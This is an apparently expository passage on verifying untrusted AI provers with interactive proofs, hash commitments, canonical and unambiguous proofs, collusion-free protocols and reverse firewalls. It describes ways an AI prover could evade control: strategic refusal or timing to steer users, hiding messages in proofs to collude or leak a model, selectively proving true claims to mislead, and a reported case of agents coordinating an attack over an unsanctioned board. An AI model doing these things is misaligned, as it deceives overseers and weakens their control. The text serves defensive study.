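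METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows that isolation can fail in practice. OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A prover in these protocols has a much smaller task, since it receives a short question and returns a few bits. A verifier that controls the hardware can run each copy without tools, network access or lasting memory, which makes isolation a reasonable assumption. The assumption is poor for agents that need tools, or for copies hosted by a company the verifier does not trust.

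If the provers exchange b bits in total, the soundness error grows by a factor of at most 2^b, because they could instead guess those bits in advance and be right with probability 2^-b. After 229 rounds with the three points, the error is below 2^-60, so a leak of 40 bits in total leaves it below 2^-20. If the provers communicate in every round, this bound stops improving with repetition once they exchange about a quarter of a bit per round. Two bits per round, enough to name one of the three points, let them pass every time.

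### A hash instead of a second prover

In 1992 Kilian showed how to bind a single prover with cryptography. His protocol uses a hash function, which condenses a string of any length into a short one, say of 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that it is infeasible to find two strings with the same hash. *Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021), which extends the security proof to provers with quantum computers, describes a protocol with these steps:

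1. The verifier picks a hash function from a suitable family and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes out a PCP and cuts it into pieces. It hashes neighbouring pieces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. It sends only the root.
3. The verifier tosses its coins and names the positions it wants to read.
4. The prover reveals the bits at these positions, together with the neighbouring hashes on the way from each position to the root.
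5. The verifier recomputes the root from this material and makes the PCP's check on the bits.

For a PCP of 2^40 bits, or 137 gigabytes, each revealed bit comes with at most 40 hashes, so revealing 60 bits takes about 77 kilobytes.

To change an answer after sending the root, the prover needs a collision. Collisions exist because there are more long strings than hashes, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them and answer as if it had never sent the root. The protocol is therefore sound only against provers with limited computing power. According to *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), its soundness error is at most the PCP's error plus the probability that the prover can break the commitment, added once for each position read.

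That probability is hard to bound. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2024) shows that the security proof has to allow for an attacker that runs much longer than the prover, because it reconstructs the hidden PCP by running the prover repeatedly. Suppose the PCP has 2^40 bits, the prover can perform 2^80 steps, and collisions in the 256-bit hash are as hard to find as possible. Apart from constant factors, the paper's bound then adds about 2.5% to the PCP's error. If the hash behaves like a random function, the added error is only about 2^-96. No known attack exploits this difference. A cautious verifier can use a 512-bit hash, which lowers the 2.5% to about 2^-91.

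When the prover is an AI system stronger than its supervisor, the verifier also has to judge whether that system could find a better attack than any human has published. Guan and colleagues doubt that it is prudent to rely on such assumptions. They cite the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis and an algorithm, dependent on that refutation, that solves the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem in subexponential time. Much of today's cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem. Neither result is an attack on a hash function, but the refutation shows that AI systems can overturn a long-trusted hardness assumption.

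On the other hand, a hash does not require isolation. After sending the root, the prover may talk to anyone and use any tool, as long as nobody can find a collision. A verifier that runs the model on its own hardware can avoid assuming either isolation or collision resistance by resetting the model to the same saved state before each question, provided the model cannot store anything outside that state.

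## When help is provably worth something, and how long it must be

Isolated provers and hash functions protect a verifier against false claims. Whether the help also gives the verifier a strict gain depends on what it could decide alone. For most of the models so far, nobody can prove that a polynomial-time verifier needs the help at all. Each gain comes down to a question about complexity classes:

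| Help | What the verifier can decide with it | Strict gain exactly if |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided hints | NP | P ≠ NP |
| Two-sided hints | NP ∩ coNP | P ≠ NP ∩ coNP |
| Conversation with one prover | PSPACE | BPP ≠ PSPACE |
| Two separated provers | NEXP | BPP ≠ NEXP |

The last two rows use BPP because a verifier in an interactive proof tosses coins.

Most theorists believe P ≠ NP, though their confidence can change with new results. Aaronson lowered his from 97% to 95% when AI systems refuted the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow and Gasarch know of no good approach to a proof. They also point out that the answer may be different in theory and in practice. If P = NP, the algorithm could still be too slow to use, and hints would keep their practical value. Solvers might also handle every case anyone cares about even if P ≠ NP, and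 hints would then save little.

### Why MIP = NEXP does not settle the matter

NEXP is larger than P, so a polynomial-time verifier with coins and two provers can decide problems that no polynomial-time machine can decide without either. This doesn't prove that the provers help, because nobody has shown that a verifier with coins and no provers cannot decide all of NEXP.

A proof that P equals BPP would settle the question, because P differs from NEXP. In October 2026 OpenAI proved the corresponding statement for machines with logarithmic memory, showing that coin flips don't let them decide anything more. Whether P equals BPP appears to have still been open in early December. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof of VP ≠ VNP gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes, and we don't even know whether polynomial time is enough to count the solutions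 of NP problems.

No relativizing argument can separate BPP from NEXP, because some oracles make them equal. Such an oracle stores the answer to every NEXP question under so many strings that a random string nearly always retrieves it, so a randomized verifier can look the answer up.

It is also open whether two provers help a verifier more than one does, since PSPACE might equal NEXP. However, Fortnow and Gasarch report that Adam Bouland and colleagues, building on other recent work, found the first oracle relative to which MIP is larger than IP. Fortnow had asked for such an oracle in a 1989 thesis.

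### Gains in queries

The simplest unconditional gain comes from checking whether a list of n entries, each 0 or 1, contains a 1. A hint that gives the position of a 1 lets the verifier confirm it with one query instead of up to n. Such a hint helps only when the list contains a 1, because the verifier must read the whole list to be sure that every entry is 0.

Two-sided hints can also save queries. For example, a verifier may need to decide whether every row of a 1,000-by-1,000 table of 0s and 1s contains a 1. If so, the hint gives the position of a 1 in each row; if not, it identifies a row of zeros. Either way, the verifier reads 1,000 entries. Without a hint or randomness, it may have to read all million, because the only 1 in each row may be in the last entry it reads there.

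This saving is as large as a two-sided hint can make it. Suppose that for every possible list some set of at most c entries proves the right answer. Then a verifier without hints needs at most c² queries:

1. It looks for a set of entries that would prove a yes and is consistent with everything it has read. If there is none, it answers no.
2. It reads all the entries in that set. If they have the required values, it answers yes.
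3. Otherwise it returns to step 1 with what it has learned.

Any proof of a yes contradicts any proof of a no in at least one entry, since otherwise a single list could contain both. If both are consistent with what the verifier has read, they contradict each other in an entry it has not read yet. In each round, the verifier therefore reads at least one new entry of every proof of a no that is still possible. These proofs have at most c entries, so after c rounds the verifier knows the answer.

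So for queries, the counterpart of P = NP is false, but the counterpart of P = NP ∩ coNP is true up to squaring. Neither fact carries over to running time. The argument doesn't count the time the verifier might need to find a consistent set of entries in step 1.

### Gains in computation without assumptions

MIP* = RE gives an unconditional gain in computation, because no machine working alone can decide every problem in RE. The gain has no practical use, since there is no limit on how long the honest provers may have to work.

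In *Tighter Circuit Lower Bounds for MA/1 With Efficient PCPs*, Cook and Moshkovitz study verifiers with coins that receive one trusted bit and a long untrusted string for each question length n. They prove that for some constant a > 1 and every k < a, there is a problem that such a verifier can decide in time n^(k+o(1)) but that no verifier with coins can decide in time O(n^k), even with O(n^k) bits of trusted advice. Here o(1) approaches zero as n grows.

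The untrusted string is a circuit that plays the prover in an interactive proof. The argument, which goes back to Rahul Santhanam, distinguishes two cases:

- If every PSPACE problem has polynomial-size circuits, the verifier can use untrusted circuits to decide all of PSPACE. PSPACE contains problems that no circuit of size n^k can solve.
- If some PSPACE problem needs larger circuits, the verifier considers a version of it with padded questions, whose length n includes meaningless extra symbols. The right amount of padding makes the necessary circuit just larger than n^k. The verifier can still run it, but no circuit of size n^k is enough.

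The trusted bit guarantees that the padding has the right length. Santhanam's verifier needs polynomially more time than the size of the circuit, because it has to run the circuit for every answer in a long conversation. Cook and Moshkovitz replace the conversation with a PCP that needs only about log n queries, even for a computation that takes 2^n steps and uses memory n.

The helped verifier gets slightly more time than its competitors, so this is not quite a strict gain. But extra time alone isn't known to give the same gain. Cook and Moshkovitz list as an open question whether every problem that takes time n⁴ has linear-size circuits.

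### Checking a learned predictor

Help can also provably reduce the number of data samples a verifier needs. In the example of diseased tissue, the 740 labelled scans measure a rule's error rate but do not show whether a better rule exists. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines a task that covers both, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification. With high probability, the verifier must either end up with a rule whose error rate is at most ε above that of the best rule in a given class, or reject.

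A proof that the provider trained the model as promised would not show that the model is good. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that the provider might have used skewed data, and that even flawless training on good data can produce a poor model.

For fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of samples needed to learn a class of rules is proportional to its VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If some rule in the class is guaranteed to make no errors, the verifier only has to estimate the error rate of the rule it is offered. The number of samples this takes does not depend on d, so the number saved grows without limit as d increases.

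Without that knowledge, an error rate of 15% could be excellent or very poor for the class. In *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, Mutreja and Shafer (2022) prove that the verifier needs at least on the order of √d samples for any class, whatever the prover does. The saving over learning is therefore at most quadratic.

Suppose the class can label a million points in every possible way. In one situation, a fresh coin toss decides the label each time a point comes up, so every rule is wrong half the time. In another, each point has a fixed label, drawn at random beforehand, so some rule in the class is always right. A dishonest prover in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest prover would in the first and offer a rule that is wrong half the time.

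The verifier can detect the difference only if it draws the same point at least twice and compares the labels. This is the birthday paradox, in which a small group of people is likely to include two with the same birthday. The chance that any point repeats is about 0.5% with 100 samples and 39% with 1,000.

A verifier can come close to this lower bound for some classes. One example is the class of rules that predict a disease when a single blood value falls in one of up to d ranges. Mutreja and Shafer's protocol works as follows:

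1. The prover divides the scale into about d/ε stretches, each containing the same share of the population, and reports how common each label is in each stretch.
2. The verifier tests this table against its own samples. It needs a number of samples proportional to the square root of the number of stretches.
3. If the table passes, the verifier uses it to work out a nearly optimal set of ranges.

The verifier uses on the order of √d/ε^2.5 samples, compared with d/ε² for learning. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 32,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving disappears when d is below about 1/ε. The protocol guarantees success only if the honest prover collects on the order of d²/ε⁴ samples, which is about a trillion in this example and far more than learning requires.

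Goldwasser and colleagues, however, construct a class for which checking takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. For functions that combine only a few simple patterns, the prover's help changes the kind of data the verifier needs. The prover chooses inputs and has them labelled, while the verifier needs only random examples.

Mutreja and Shafer also propose that the verifier ask for a result about as good as a particular algorithm would have produced, which is a more practical target than the best rule in a class. Some algorithms use data only to estimate how often each of d mutually exclusive events occurs, to within a margin τ. Running such an algorithm takes on the order of d/τ² samples, and checking its results takes about √d/τ².

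### How much a short hint can save

A hint that the verifier can check cannot be both very short and very valuable. Suppose the verifier finishes in time t, including the check, when given the right b-bit hint. Without a prover, it can try every string of b bits until one passes, which takes time at most 2^b · t. The hint therefore saves at most a factor of 2^b.

If a verifier would need at least a year to solve a problem alone, a hint that reduces the work to a one-second check must be at least 25 bits long. This kind of bound is nearly exact for finding a 1 in a list of a million entries, where the position takes 20 bits and replaces up to a million queries with one. Often the bound is far from exact. A saving as large as the one for RSA-250 requires at least 37 bits, but a prime factor of that number has 415. Don Coppersmith showed in 1996 that about half of a factor's bits are enough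 to recover the rest quickly.

A hint of c·log₂ n bits saves at most a factor of n^c. Written hints can therefore give a polynomial-time verifier a strict gain only if their length grows faster than every multiple of log n.

If the check is randomized, trying every b-bit string also gives a false claim 2^b chances to pass, so the verifier must first make each check more reliable. For a 20-bit hint and a check with soundness error 1/2, running the check thirty times on each string reduces the total error to at most 2^20 · 2^-30, or about 0.1%, but takes about 31 million checks.

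The bound does not apply to trusted hints. Beigi, Etesami and Gohari (2014) observe in *The Value of Help Bits in Randomized and Average-Case Complexity* that one trusted bit answers any yes-or-no question. A verifier that tries both values of the bit gets both possible answers and cannot tell which is right.

Trusted hints are limited when one hint has to serve several questions. Suppose two trusted bits were always enough to answer three satisfiability questions quickly. There are eight possible combinations of answers but only four possible hints, so a verifier without the helper could try all four hints and rule out at least four combinations. Beigi and colleagues cite theorems that any problem for which even one combination can always be ruled out this way is in P/poly, and that for satisfiability it would make P equal to NP. So unless P = NP, even a trusted party cannot compress the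 answers to satisfiability questions in this way.

### Provers who say little

A one-bit reply in a conversation can help a verifier more than a one-bit written hint. In each round of the protocol for showing that two networks differ, the prover replies with a single bit. The verifier already knows the correct reply, so it would gain nothing by trying both replies itself. It is testing whether the prover can reply correctly without knowing the verifier's coin toss.

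The limit on short hints therefore needs a new argument for conversations. In 1998 Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad proved several versions:

- If both parties together send c bits, a verifier with coins can decide the problem alone in time 2^(O(c)) times a polynomial in n.
- If the coins are public and the prover sends b bits, however much the verifier sends, the time is 2^(O(b log b)) times a polynomial.
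- If the coins are secret, the same time is enough for a verifier that also has an NP oracle.

One bit from the prover can be useful in the protocol for two networks because the coins are secret and the verifier's message contains a whole network.

Goldreich, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson added another limit in 2001. If the prover needs to send only b bits to support every yes-answer, then the no-answers also have interactive proofs, with a constant number of rounds and complexity that grows exponentially only in b. In the network example, the answer is no when the networks are the same, and a relabelling that turns one into the other proves it.

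For satisfiability, the theorem implies that a prover must send more than O(log n) bits unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If O(log n) bits were enough, unsatisfiable formulas would have constant-round, polynomial-time interactive proofs, which theorists consider unlikely. A satisfying assignment may be somewhat compressible, but theorists don't expect interaction to reduce it to a few bits.

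### Helpers with too little information

A prover can also send many bits that contain little information. Arvind and colleagues consider oracles whose replies to all queries of length up to n can be computed in polynomial time from some string of c·log n bits. The verifier can try all n^c strings and simulate the oracle for each one. For n = 1,000 and c = 2, that is about a million possible oracles. A verifier whose provers have access only to such an oracle can decide only problems in BPP, even if the provers answer thousands of queries. Ko had already shown that deterministic robust machines with one-sided help from these oracles can decide only problems in P.

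Arvind and colleagues prove the same for oracles that rarely answer yes. For every n, such an oracle answers yes to at most k strings with lengths from n to 2^n. There are too many possible oracles to try, because these strings can be long and arbitrary, but a single run of the verifier makes a limited number of queries. With 1,000 queries in this length range and k = 2, there are only 500,501 ways to place at most two yes answers, and the verifier can try them all. There are so few shorter strings that it can try every combination of answers to them too.

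This simulation could accept a false claim, because almost every run might have some pattern of replies that makes it accept, with a different pattern each time. That would be like letting a prover choose its answers after seeing the coin tosses. When a run accepts, the verifier therefore fixes the set of strings that received a yes and tests that set in 2^(k+5) further runs with fresh coins (128 runs for k = 2). A set that passed only because it suited one run will almost certainly fail all of them.

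Provers in P/poly (circuits of polynomial size) can contain much more information. A trained neural network of moderate size is one example. Arvind and colleagues show that such provers can help with every sparse problem in NP, as universal witnesses can. If these provers never gave a strict gain, a randomized machine could solve every problem in NE in time 2^(cn) for some constant c, which seems unlikely.

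### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changed

A satisfying assignment for a 3-SAT formula with n variables is an n-bit hint, so it can save at most a factor of about 2^n. While the exponential time hypothesis stood, it implied a saving of at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c > 0, apart from polynomial factors. OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time

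(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

For every fixed c > 0, the worst-case saving is therefore smaller than 2^(cn) once n is large enough. Whether the saving is more than polynomial still depends on whether P equals NP. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms can also count the satisfying assignments.

The result also lowers the general bound for hints that are quick to check. A verifier that runs for T steps can read at most T bits of a hint, so trying every hint could take about 2^T steps. Fortnow and Gasarch credit Bernardo Subercaseaux with the observation that a machine can now do the same work in time

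2^(O(T (log log T)³ / √log T)).

This improves on the 2^b bound from trying all hints only if the check takes little longer than reading the hint.

For many other problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, the refutation gives no faster algorithm. The best known algorithms for subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, still take about 2^(n/2) steps. Translating such problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm loses its advantage. To get subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way, researchers would have to solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(o(1))), and the new bound is far larger than that.

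Theorems that relied on the hypothesis have lost their support, but their conclusions may still be true. One such conclusion was that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time at least 2^(cn) for some c > 0. The gains in queries and samples are unconditional, and MIP* = RE doesn't depend on the hypothesis either.

Practical work with formulas has not changed either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of the algorithm with the stated running time is just exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large. Some researchers hope to derive a practical method from the proof, but Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no such method will ever beat the solvers already in use, which learn a new clause from every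 contradiction.

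## What a sound proof still lets the prover choose

When several results are correct, the prover may be able to choose which one the verifier gets. Soundness doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't restrict what the prover does when the claim is true.

A manipulation channel is a way for the prover's choices to change what the verifier does. There is one if two provers with different aims, proving the same true claim, would lead the verifier to act differently. This includes differences in the verifier's answer, how long it takes, how it uses the proof and what it asks next. If the prover can bring about any of N different outcomes, it controls log₂ N bits.

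In Freivalds' check, the prover controls one bit, since it can only send the product or withhold it. Every useful proof system leaves the prover at least one bit of choice for true claims, because any prover can stay silent.

### Refusing and delaying

For each true claim, the prover can give a proof or refuse, so it controls one bit per question. If a verifier asks for proofs of 30 true claims, the prover can choose among 2^30 (about a billion) patterns of proofs and refusals. The pattern matters because people usually choose their next question based on earlier answers.

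*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, an online proposal for using an untrusted AI system as the prover in an interactive proof, describes this danger as strategic non-cooperation. The system could withhold some answers so that its users ask different questions and drift towards a plan that suits it. The proposal calls this a potentially fatal obstacle and suggests two responses:

- The users can replace or modify a system that they suspect of holding back. But they need to know how hard each question is, because a failure on a hard question is no evidence of bad faith.
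- The users can decide in advance which question will follow each possible pattern of answers. The prover still chooses the pattern, but if the plan has only eight possible endings, it controls at most three bits of the outcome. The drawback is that the users may not be able to write a good plan before they have seen any answers.

A verifier can also mistake a prover's refusal for a negative answer, unless it demands a proof of either the claim or its negation. Interactive proofs allow this for every problem in PSPACE. If the verifier responds to a refusal by doing what it would have done without a prover, the prover can only help or be absent, much as with a robust machine, though it can still choose when to help.

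A prover can convey more information by choosing when to answer than by choosing whether to answer. Suppose the prover has ten minutes to answer and the verifier acts as soon as a proof arrives. If the exact second of arrival affects what happens next, the prover can choose among 600 moments or stay silent, which lets it convey more than nine bits. To prevent this, Paul Christiano (2010) proposes in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* that the verifier's software accept messages only during the ten minutes and always report the result when they are over.

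### Twenty bits in a schedule

The prover has much more control when the verifier goes on to use the witness. Suppose a hospital needs a monthly schedule for its operating theatres that obeys every rule about staff, rooms and equipment. Exactly 2^20 (1,048,576) schedules do, but they are so rare among all possible schedules that the hospital can't find one by itself. A prover sends a schedule, and a program confirms that it obeys every rule.

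The prover could choose freely among 2^20 schedules, so it controls 20 bits. It could use them to send any four-letter word in code to an accomplice who reads the noticeboard. It could also use them to settle about 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain surgeon works on a certain Tuesday, if each question splits the remaining schedules roughly in half. If the schedules' value to the prover followed a bell curve, the best of a million would typically be almost five standard deviations above the average.

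More careful checking won't help, since all these schedules are valid. The hospital can add rules for the things it cares about only if it can identify them. Otherwise it must take the choice away from the prover.

### Letting the verifier's coins choose

One way to do this comes from Vazirani and Valiant (1986), in *NP is as easy as detecting unique solutions*. The verifier adds random constraints, as in the odd-or-even proofs of unsatisfiability, until only one valid schedule is likely to be left. Each schedule is a string of bits, and each constraint concerns a parity, that is, whether a number is odd or even:

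1. The verifier tosses a coin for every position in the string to decide whether the constraint includes that position.
2. It tosses one more coin to decide whether the number of 1s in the included positions must be even or odd.

For example, the string 10110 satisfies a constraint that requires an even number of 1s in positions 1, 2 and 4, because those positions contain 1, 0 and 1.

A given schedule satisfies a random constraint with probability 1/2. Two different schedules both satisfy it with probability 1/4, because they differ in at least one position, and the coin toss for that position determines whether their parities agree. With 22 constraints, these probabilities become 2^-22 and 2^-44.

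A particular schedule is therefore the only survivor with probability at least 2^-22 − (2^20 − 1)·2^-44. The first term is the chance that it survives, and the second is an upper limit on the chance that another schedule survives with it. Only one schedule can be the sole survivor, so we can add these probabilities over all 2^20 schedules, which gives a chance of at least about 1/4 − 1/16 = 0.1875 that exactly one survives. *Proof of Valiant-Vazirani, Counting* (Bun, 2023) uses this calculation to prove the isolation lemma.

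When exactly one schedule survives, the prover must send that schedule or nothing. The verifier's coin flips determine which schedule survives. Each schedule has a probability between 0.75·2^-22 and 2^-22 of being the sole survivor, so none is more than a third more likely than any other.

With 22 constraints, the average number of surviving schedules is 1/4, so the probability that none survive is at least 3/4. Two or more survive with probability at most 1/32, and the prover can then choose among them. With 30 constraints, that probability falls below one in two million, but only about one attempt in a thousand leaves any schedule.

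### Why a failed attempt needs a proof

When no schedule survives, the verifier has to draw new constraints. A dishonest prover can therefore report that nothing survived whenever it dislikes the schedule that did. The verifier expects such reports at least three times out of four, so they arouse no suspicion.

A hundred attempts produce 25 survivors on average, so the prover can wait for a schedule among its favourite 4%, which will turn up about once. This gives it back between four and five of its 20 bits. If the verifier made four million attempts, the prover's single favourite would turn up about once on average.

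Choosing the constraints differently doesn't make failures rare in general. The hospital is unlikely to know how many valid schedules exist. If it has to guess the right number of constraints for strings of n bits, the guaranteed probability of success drops from 0.1875 to 1/(8n). *Is Valiant–Vazirani's Isolation Probability Improvable?* (Dell, Kabanets and colleagues, 2011) proves that if a method chooses the constraints without looking at the rules, its success probability must shrink at least as fast as 1/n. An efficient method that does look at the rules could succeed with probability above 2/3 only if P/poly contained NP, which few researchers expect.

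The verifier should therefore accept a report of failure only with a proof. The prover can use the sum-check protocol to prove that no schedule obeys both the rules and the random constraints, because this means proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. The same protocol can prove that exactly one schedule survived, so the prover can't choose among several. If the prover doesn't complete the proof, the verifier must treat this as a refusal rather than a failed attempt. Otherwise the prover can keep forcing new attempts until a schedule it likes survives.

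A verifier that can obtain such proofs can more simply ask for the valid schedule that comes first in dictionary order, with a proof that no valid schedule comes earlier. This takes one proof instead of several attempts. However, whoever decides how to write schedules as strings influences which one comes first, so the prover must have no part in that decision. Either way, an honest prover may need exponential time to produce the proof.

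### Proofs with one acceptable answer

In some problems, such as factoring, each true claim has only one witness, so the prover has no choice about which one to send. These problems form the class UP. The unique certified advice of Hirsch and Volkovich also leaves the prover no choice when the help arrives before the question is known.

Nobody knows whether UP equals NP. Dell and colleagues explain that the two are equal if and only if an efficient procedure can turn every satisfiable formula into one with a single satisfying assignment, while keeping unsatisfiable formulas unsatisfiable. The new formula may have different variables, so its one assignment would prove that a valid schedule exists but might not be a schedule the hospital could use.

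Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden (2017), in *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs*, study proofs for verifiers that want a solution and not just a yes or no. Every question that has solutions gets one canonical solution s. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- With an honest prover, the verifier outputs s with probability at least 2/3.
- With any prover, the verifier outputs either s or a rejection with probability at least 2/3.

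The second condition extends soundness to cover a prover that steers the verifier among correct solutions. If the verifier accepts any solution other than the canonical one, s, that counts as a failure, even if the solution is correct. For any problem in NP, s can be the first solution in dictionary order. The sum-check protocol can prove that a solution is the first, but the number of rounds grows with the length of the question.

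A fixed number of rounds is enough for some problems. For example, the verifier may have two networks that differ only in their labels and want a relabelling that turns the first into the second. If each network consists of ten people who all know each other, there are 3,628,800 correct relabellings, which gives the prover almost 22 bits of choice. Goldwasser and colleagues remove this choice by making the prover show that its relabelling is the first in dictionary order. If the relabelling sends point 1 to point 3, the prover must show that no correct relabelling sends point 1 to point 1 or point 2. To test the claim about point 2, the verifier marks point 1 in the first network and point 2 in the second. The claim is true exactly if the marked networks differ by more than their labels, which the protocol with secretly shuffled networks can prove. The prover does the same for the remaining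 points, keeping the earlier ones marked. Ten points need at most 45 such proofs, which can all run at the same time.

Such short protocols probably don't exist for satisfiability and the other hardest problems in NP. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a protocol with a fixed number of rounds for these problems would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. Getting a usable answer without leaving the prover a choice therefore probably takes more rounds than accepting any valid answer.

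### Catching a prover that departs from the script

A canonical result still leaves the prover free to vary its messages if several conversations lead to the same result. In *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020) define a stricter kind of proof, the unambiguous interactive proof, in which the prover has only one successful strategy. It prescribes every message the prover sends, whether the claim is true or false. If the prover departs from the prescribed messages at any point, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε over its remaining coin tosses, even if the claim is true.

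Every unambiguous proof is also sound. When the claim is false, a prover that follows the script leads the verifier to answer "false", and the verifier almost certainly rejects a prover that departs from the script.

The sum-check protocol already has this property. In the example with three satisfying assignments, the honest prover's first message was X + 1. A prover defending the true count of 3 could instead send 3X, which would pass the first check because 0 + 3 = 3. But modulo 101 the two polynomials agree only at 51. If the verifier draws any other number, the prover has to defend a false value, and the remaining rounds will probably expose it. Across the three rounds, a prover that deviates from the honest messages goes undetected with probability at most 3/101, even though its claim is true.

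Repetition doesn't reduce this error as it does the soundness error. Suppose the verifier runs 20 copies of a protocol with ε = 1/2 and accepts only if every copy does. To get a false claim accepted, a prover must cheat successfully in all 20 copies. But if the claim is true, the prover can change a message in one copy, follow the protocol in the others and go undetected half the time. Reingold and colleagues mention that the error can be reduced with overhead roughly exponential in the number of rounds. In the sum-check protocol, using a larger prime reduces both errors.

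Reingold and colleagues introduced these proofs to check many computations together with much less computation than checking each one separately. To do this, they needed to catch the prover whenever it deviated in any of them, and protection against manipulation came as a by-product.

### Hidden messages

A prover's choice of message matters even to a verifier that ignores the choice, because someone else may be able to read it. Gustavus Simmons introduced the term "subliminal channel" in the 1980s for a way to hide secret messages inside permitted communication. Two supposedly separated provers could use such a channel to coordinate their answers.

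*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge*, by Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, describes a server that answers queries with a secret trained classifier and proves each answer correct. Malicious software on the server could leak the classifier by hiding it in the proofs. If each proof contained 256 bits that an honest prover would choose at random, 31 million proofs could carry a one-gigabyte model. If the software encrypted the model well, nobody watching the network would notice, because the encrypted data would look like random bits.

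The proofs in this example are zero-knowledge proofs, from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Zero knowledge protects the prover's secrets rather than protecting the verifier from manipulation. It guarantees that a prover that follows the protocol doesn't reveal its secrets, however the verifier behaves, but it doesn't restrict a prover that wants to reveal something. It even makes hidden messages easier to send, because zero-knowledge proofs must use randomness for all but easy problems, and the prover can hide a message in any random choice it makes.

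Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, faced the same difficulty with card games played without a dealer. The players exchange random-looking messages to shuffle and deal, and two cheats could use these to tell each other their cards. Detection is hopeless, since theorists have proved that hidden messages can't be detected in any communication with enough randomness. Removing the randomness would make the shuffling insecure. The solution divides the protocol into two phases:

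1. Before the game starts, the players fix all the random numbers they will need, partly by exchanging sealed envelopes. Cheats may send hidden messages in this phase, but they have no cards to talk about yet.
2. During the game, each player's messages follow from its moves and the fixed random numbers. For every move there is only one message that the other players will accept, and they can check this without learning the random numbers.

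A cheat can still signal through moves such as bets, which no protocol can prevent without changing the game. A collusion-free protocol also requires rules that make every move public. Lepinski and colleagues show that such a protocol exists for ordinary draw poker, in which players announce which cards they are replacing, but not for a variant in which the others learn only how many cards a player replaces. The protocol also doesn't stop players from signalling by timing their messages, winking or coughing.

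Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace the envelopes with a single message from each party before the prover learns what it will have to prove. The prover then has no practical choice in its later messages, as long as at least one of the two parties was honest at the start. They show that if both were dishonest, this goal is attainable only for problems in BPP. A verifier that wants to prevent an untrusted prover from signalling to outsiders therefore needs only to be honest itself. In *Fair-Zero Knowledge*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat also consider a prover with several verifiers, some of which may be its accomplices. If an honest verifier accepts a proof in their system, the other verifiers have learned from it only that the claim is true.

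Recent constructions need less interaction. *Unique NIZKs and Steganography Detection* (Quach, Tyner and Wichs, 2025) describes one in which the prover publishes a key once and then sends each proof as a single message. The paper also applies the method to monitoring other software for hidden leaks. The construction's security depends on the assumption that a problem called learning with errors is hard, so a prover that could solve it would escape the restriction.

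Even then, the cryptography removes only the choice of how to prove a claim from a given witness, so the prover can still choose which witness to use. A prover that can produce two different proofs of the same claim must know two different witnesses. One that knows a million valid schedules may be able to produce a million different proofs that a schedule exists.

### Washing the messages

Another approach lets the prover choose its messages and then destroys anything hidden in them. A program called a reverse firewall does this by re-randomizing the messages that pass between a possibly corrupted computer and the outside world.

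A protocol by Claus Schnorr shows how this can work. The prover has to show that it knows a secret number w for which h = g^w, where g and h are public and finding w from them is hard. It picks a random u and sends a = g^u. The verifier replies with a random number c, the prover sends z = u + cw, and the verifier accepts if g^z = a·h^c. Corrupted software could choose u so that a carries a hidden message. The firewall picks its own random number s and forwards a·g^s in place of a, and later z + s in place of z. The verifier's equation still holds because both sides gain the factor g^s, but a·g^s is completely random, whatever u was.

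In *Cryptographic reverse firewalls for interactive proof systems*, Ganesh, Magri and Venturi (2020) construct reverse firewalls for a large class of interactive proofs that they call malleable. The firewalls work with existing provers and verifiers without changes to either, and they don't need to know the prover's secret.

The method works only on messages that a program can replace with equivalent random ones. It doesn't work on the hospital's schedule, because a random change would usually break a rule, and finding another valid schedule is the problem the hospital couldn't solve.

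### Choosing which true claims to prove

A prover that can choose what to prove can mislead without making a false claim or sending an unusual message. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of heart monitors. Supplier A's monitors failed three safety tests and supplier B's failed five. The prover proves each of A's three failures and doesn't mention B's, so the hospital buys B's monitors, the worse product, even though every proof is sound.

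If 1,000 true statements bear on a decision and the prover selects ten of them to prove, it has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible selections, or about 78 bits of choice. None of the methods for unique proofs reduces this number, because they apply only after someone has fixed the claim.

A verifier that sets the questions itself can ask for the result of every test, or of a random sample if there are too many. It can also phrase the claim to cover omissions, for example by asking for a proof that each supplier's list of failures is complete. Such a claim has to refer to a complete record of the tests. Without one, a proof system can't handle the statement "B failed no other test".

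In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, if a buyer knows that a seller could prove the quality of its goods, the buyer should take silence as a sign of low quality. Sellers of all but the worst goods then have a reason to disclose. This argument requires the buyer to know what the seller can prove. A verifier that uses a prover because it can't judge the matter itself often doesn't know what the prover can prove.

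### When the reader is a person

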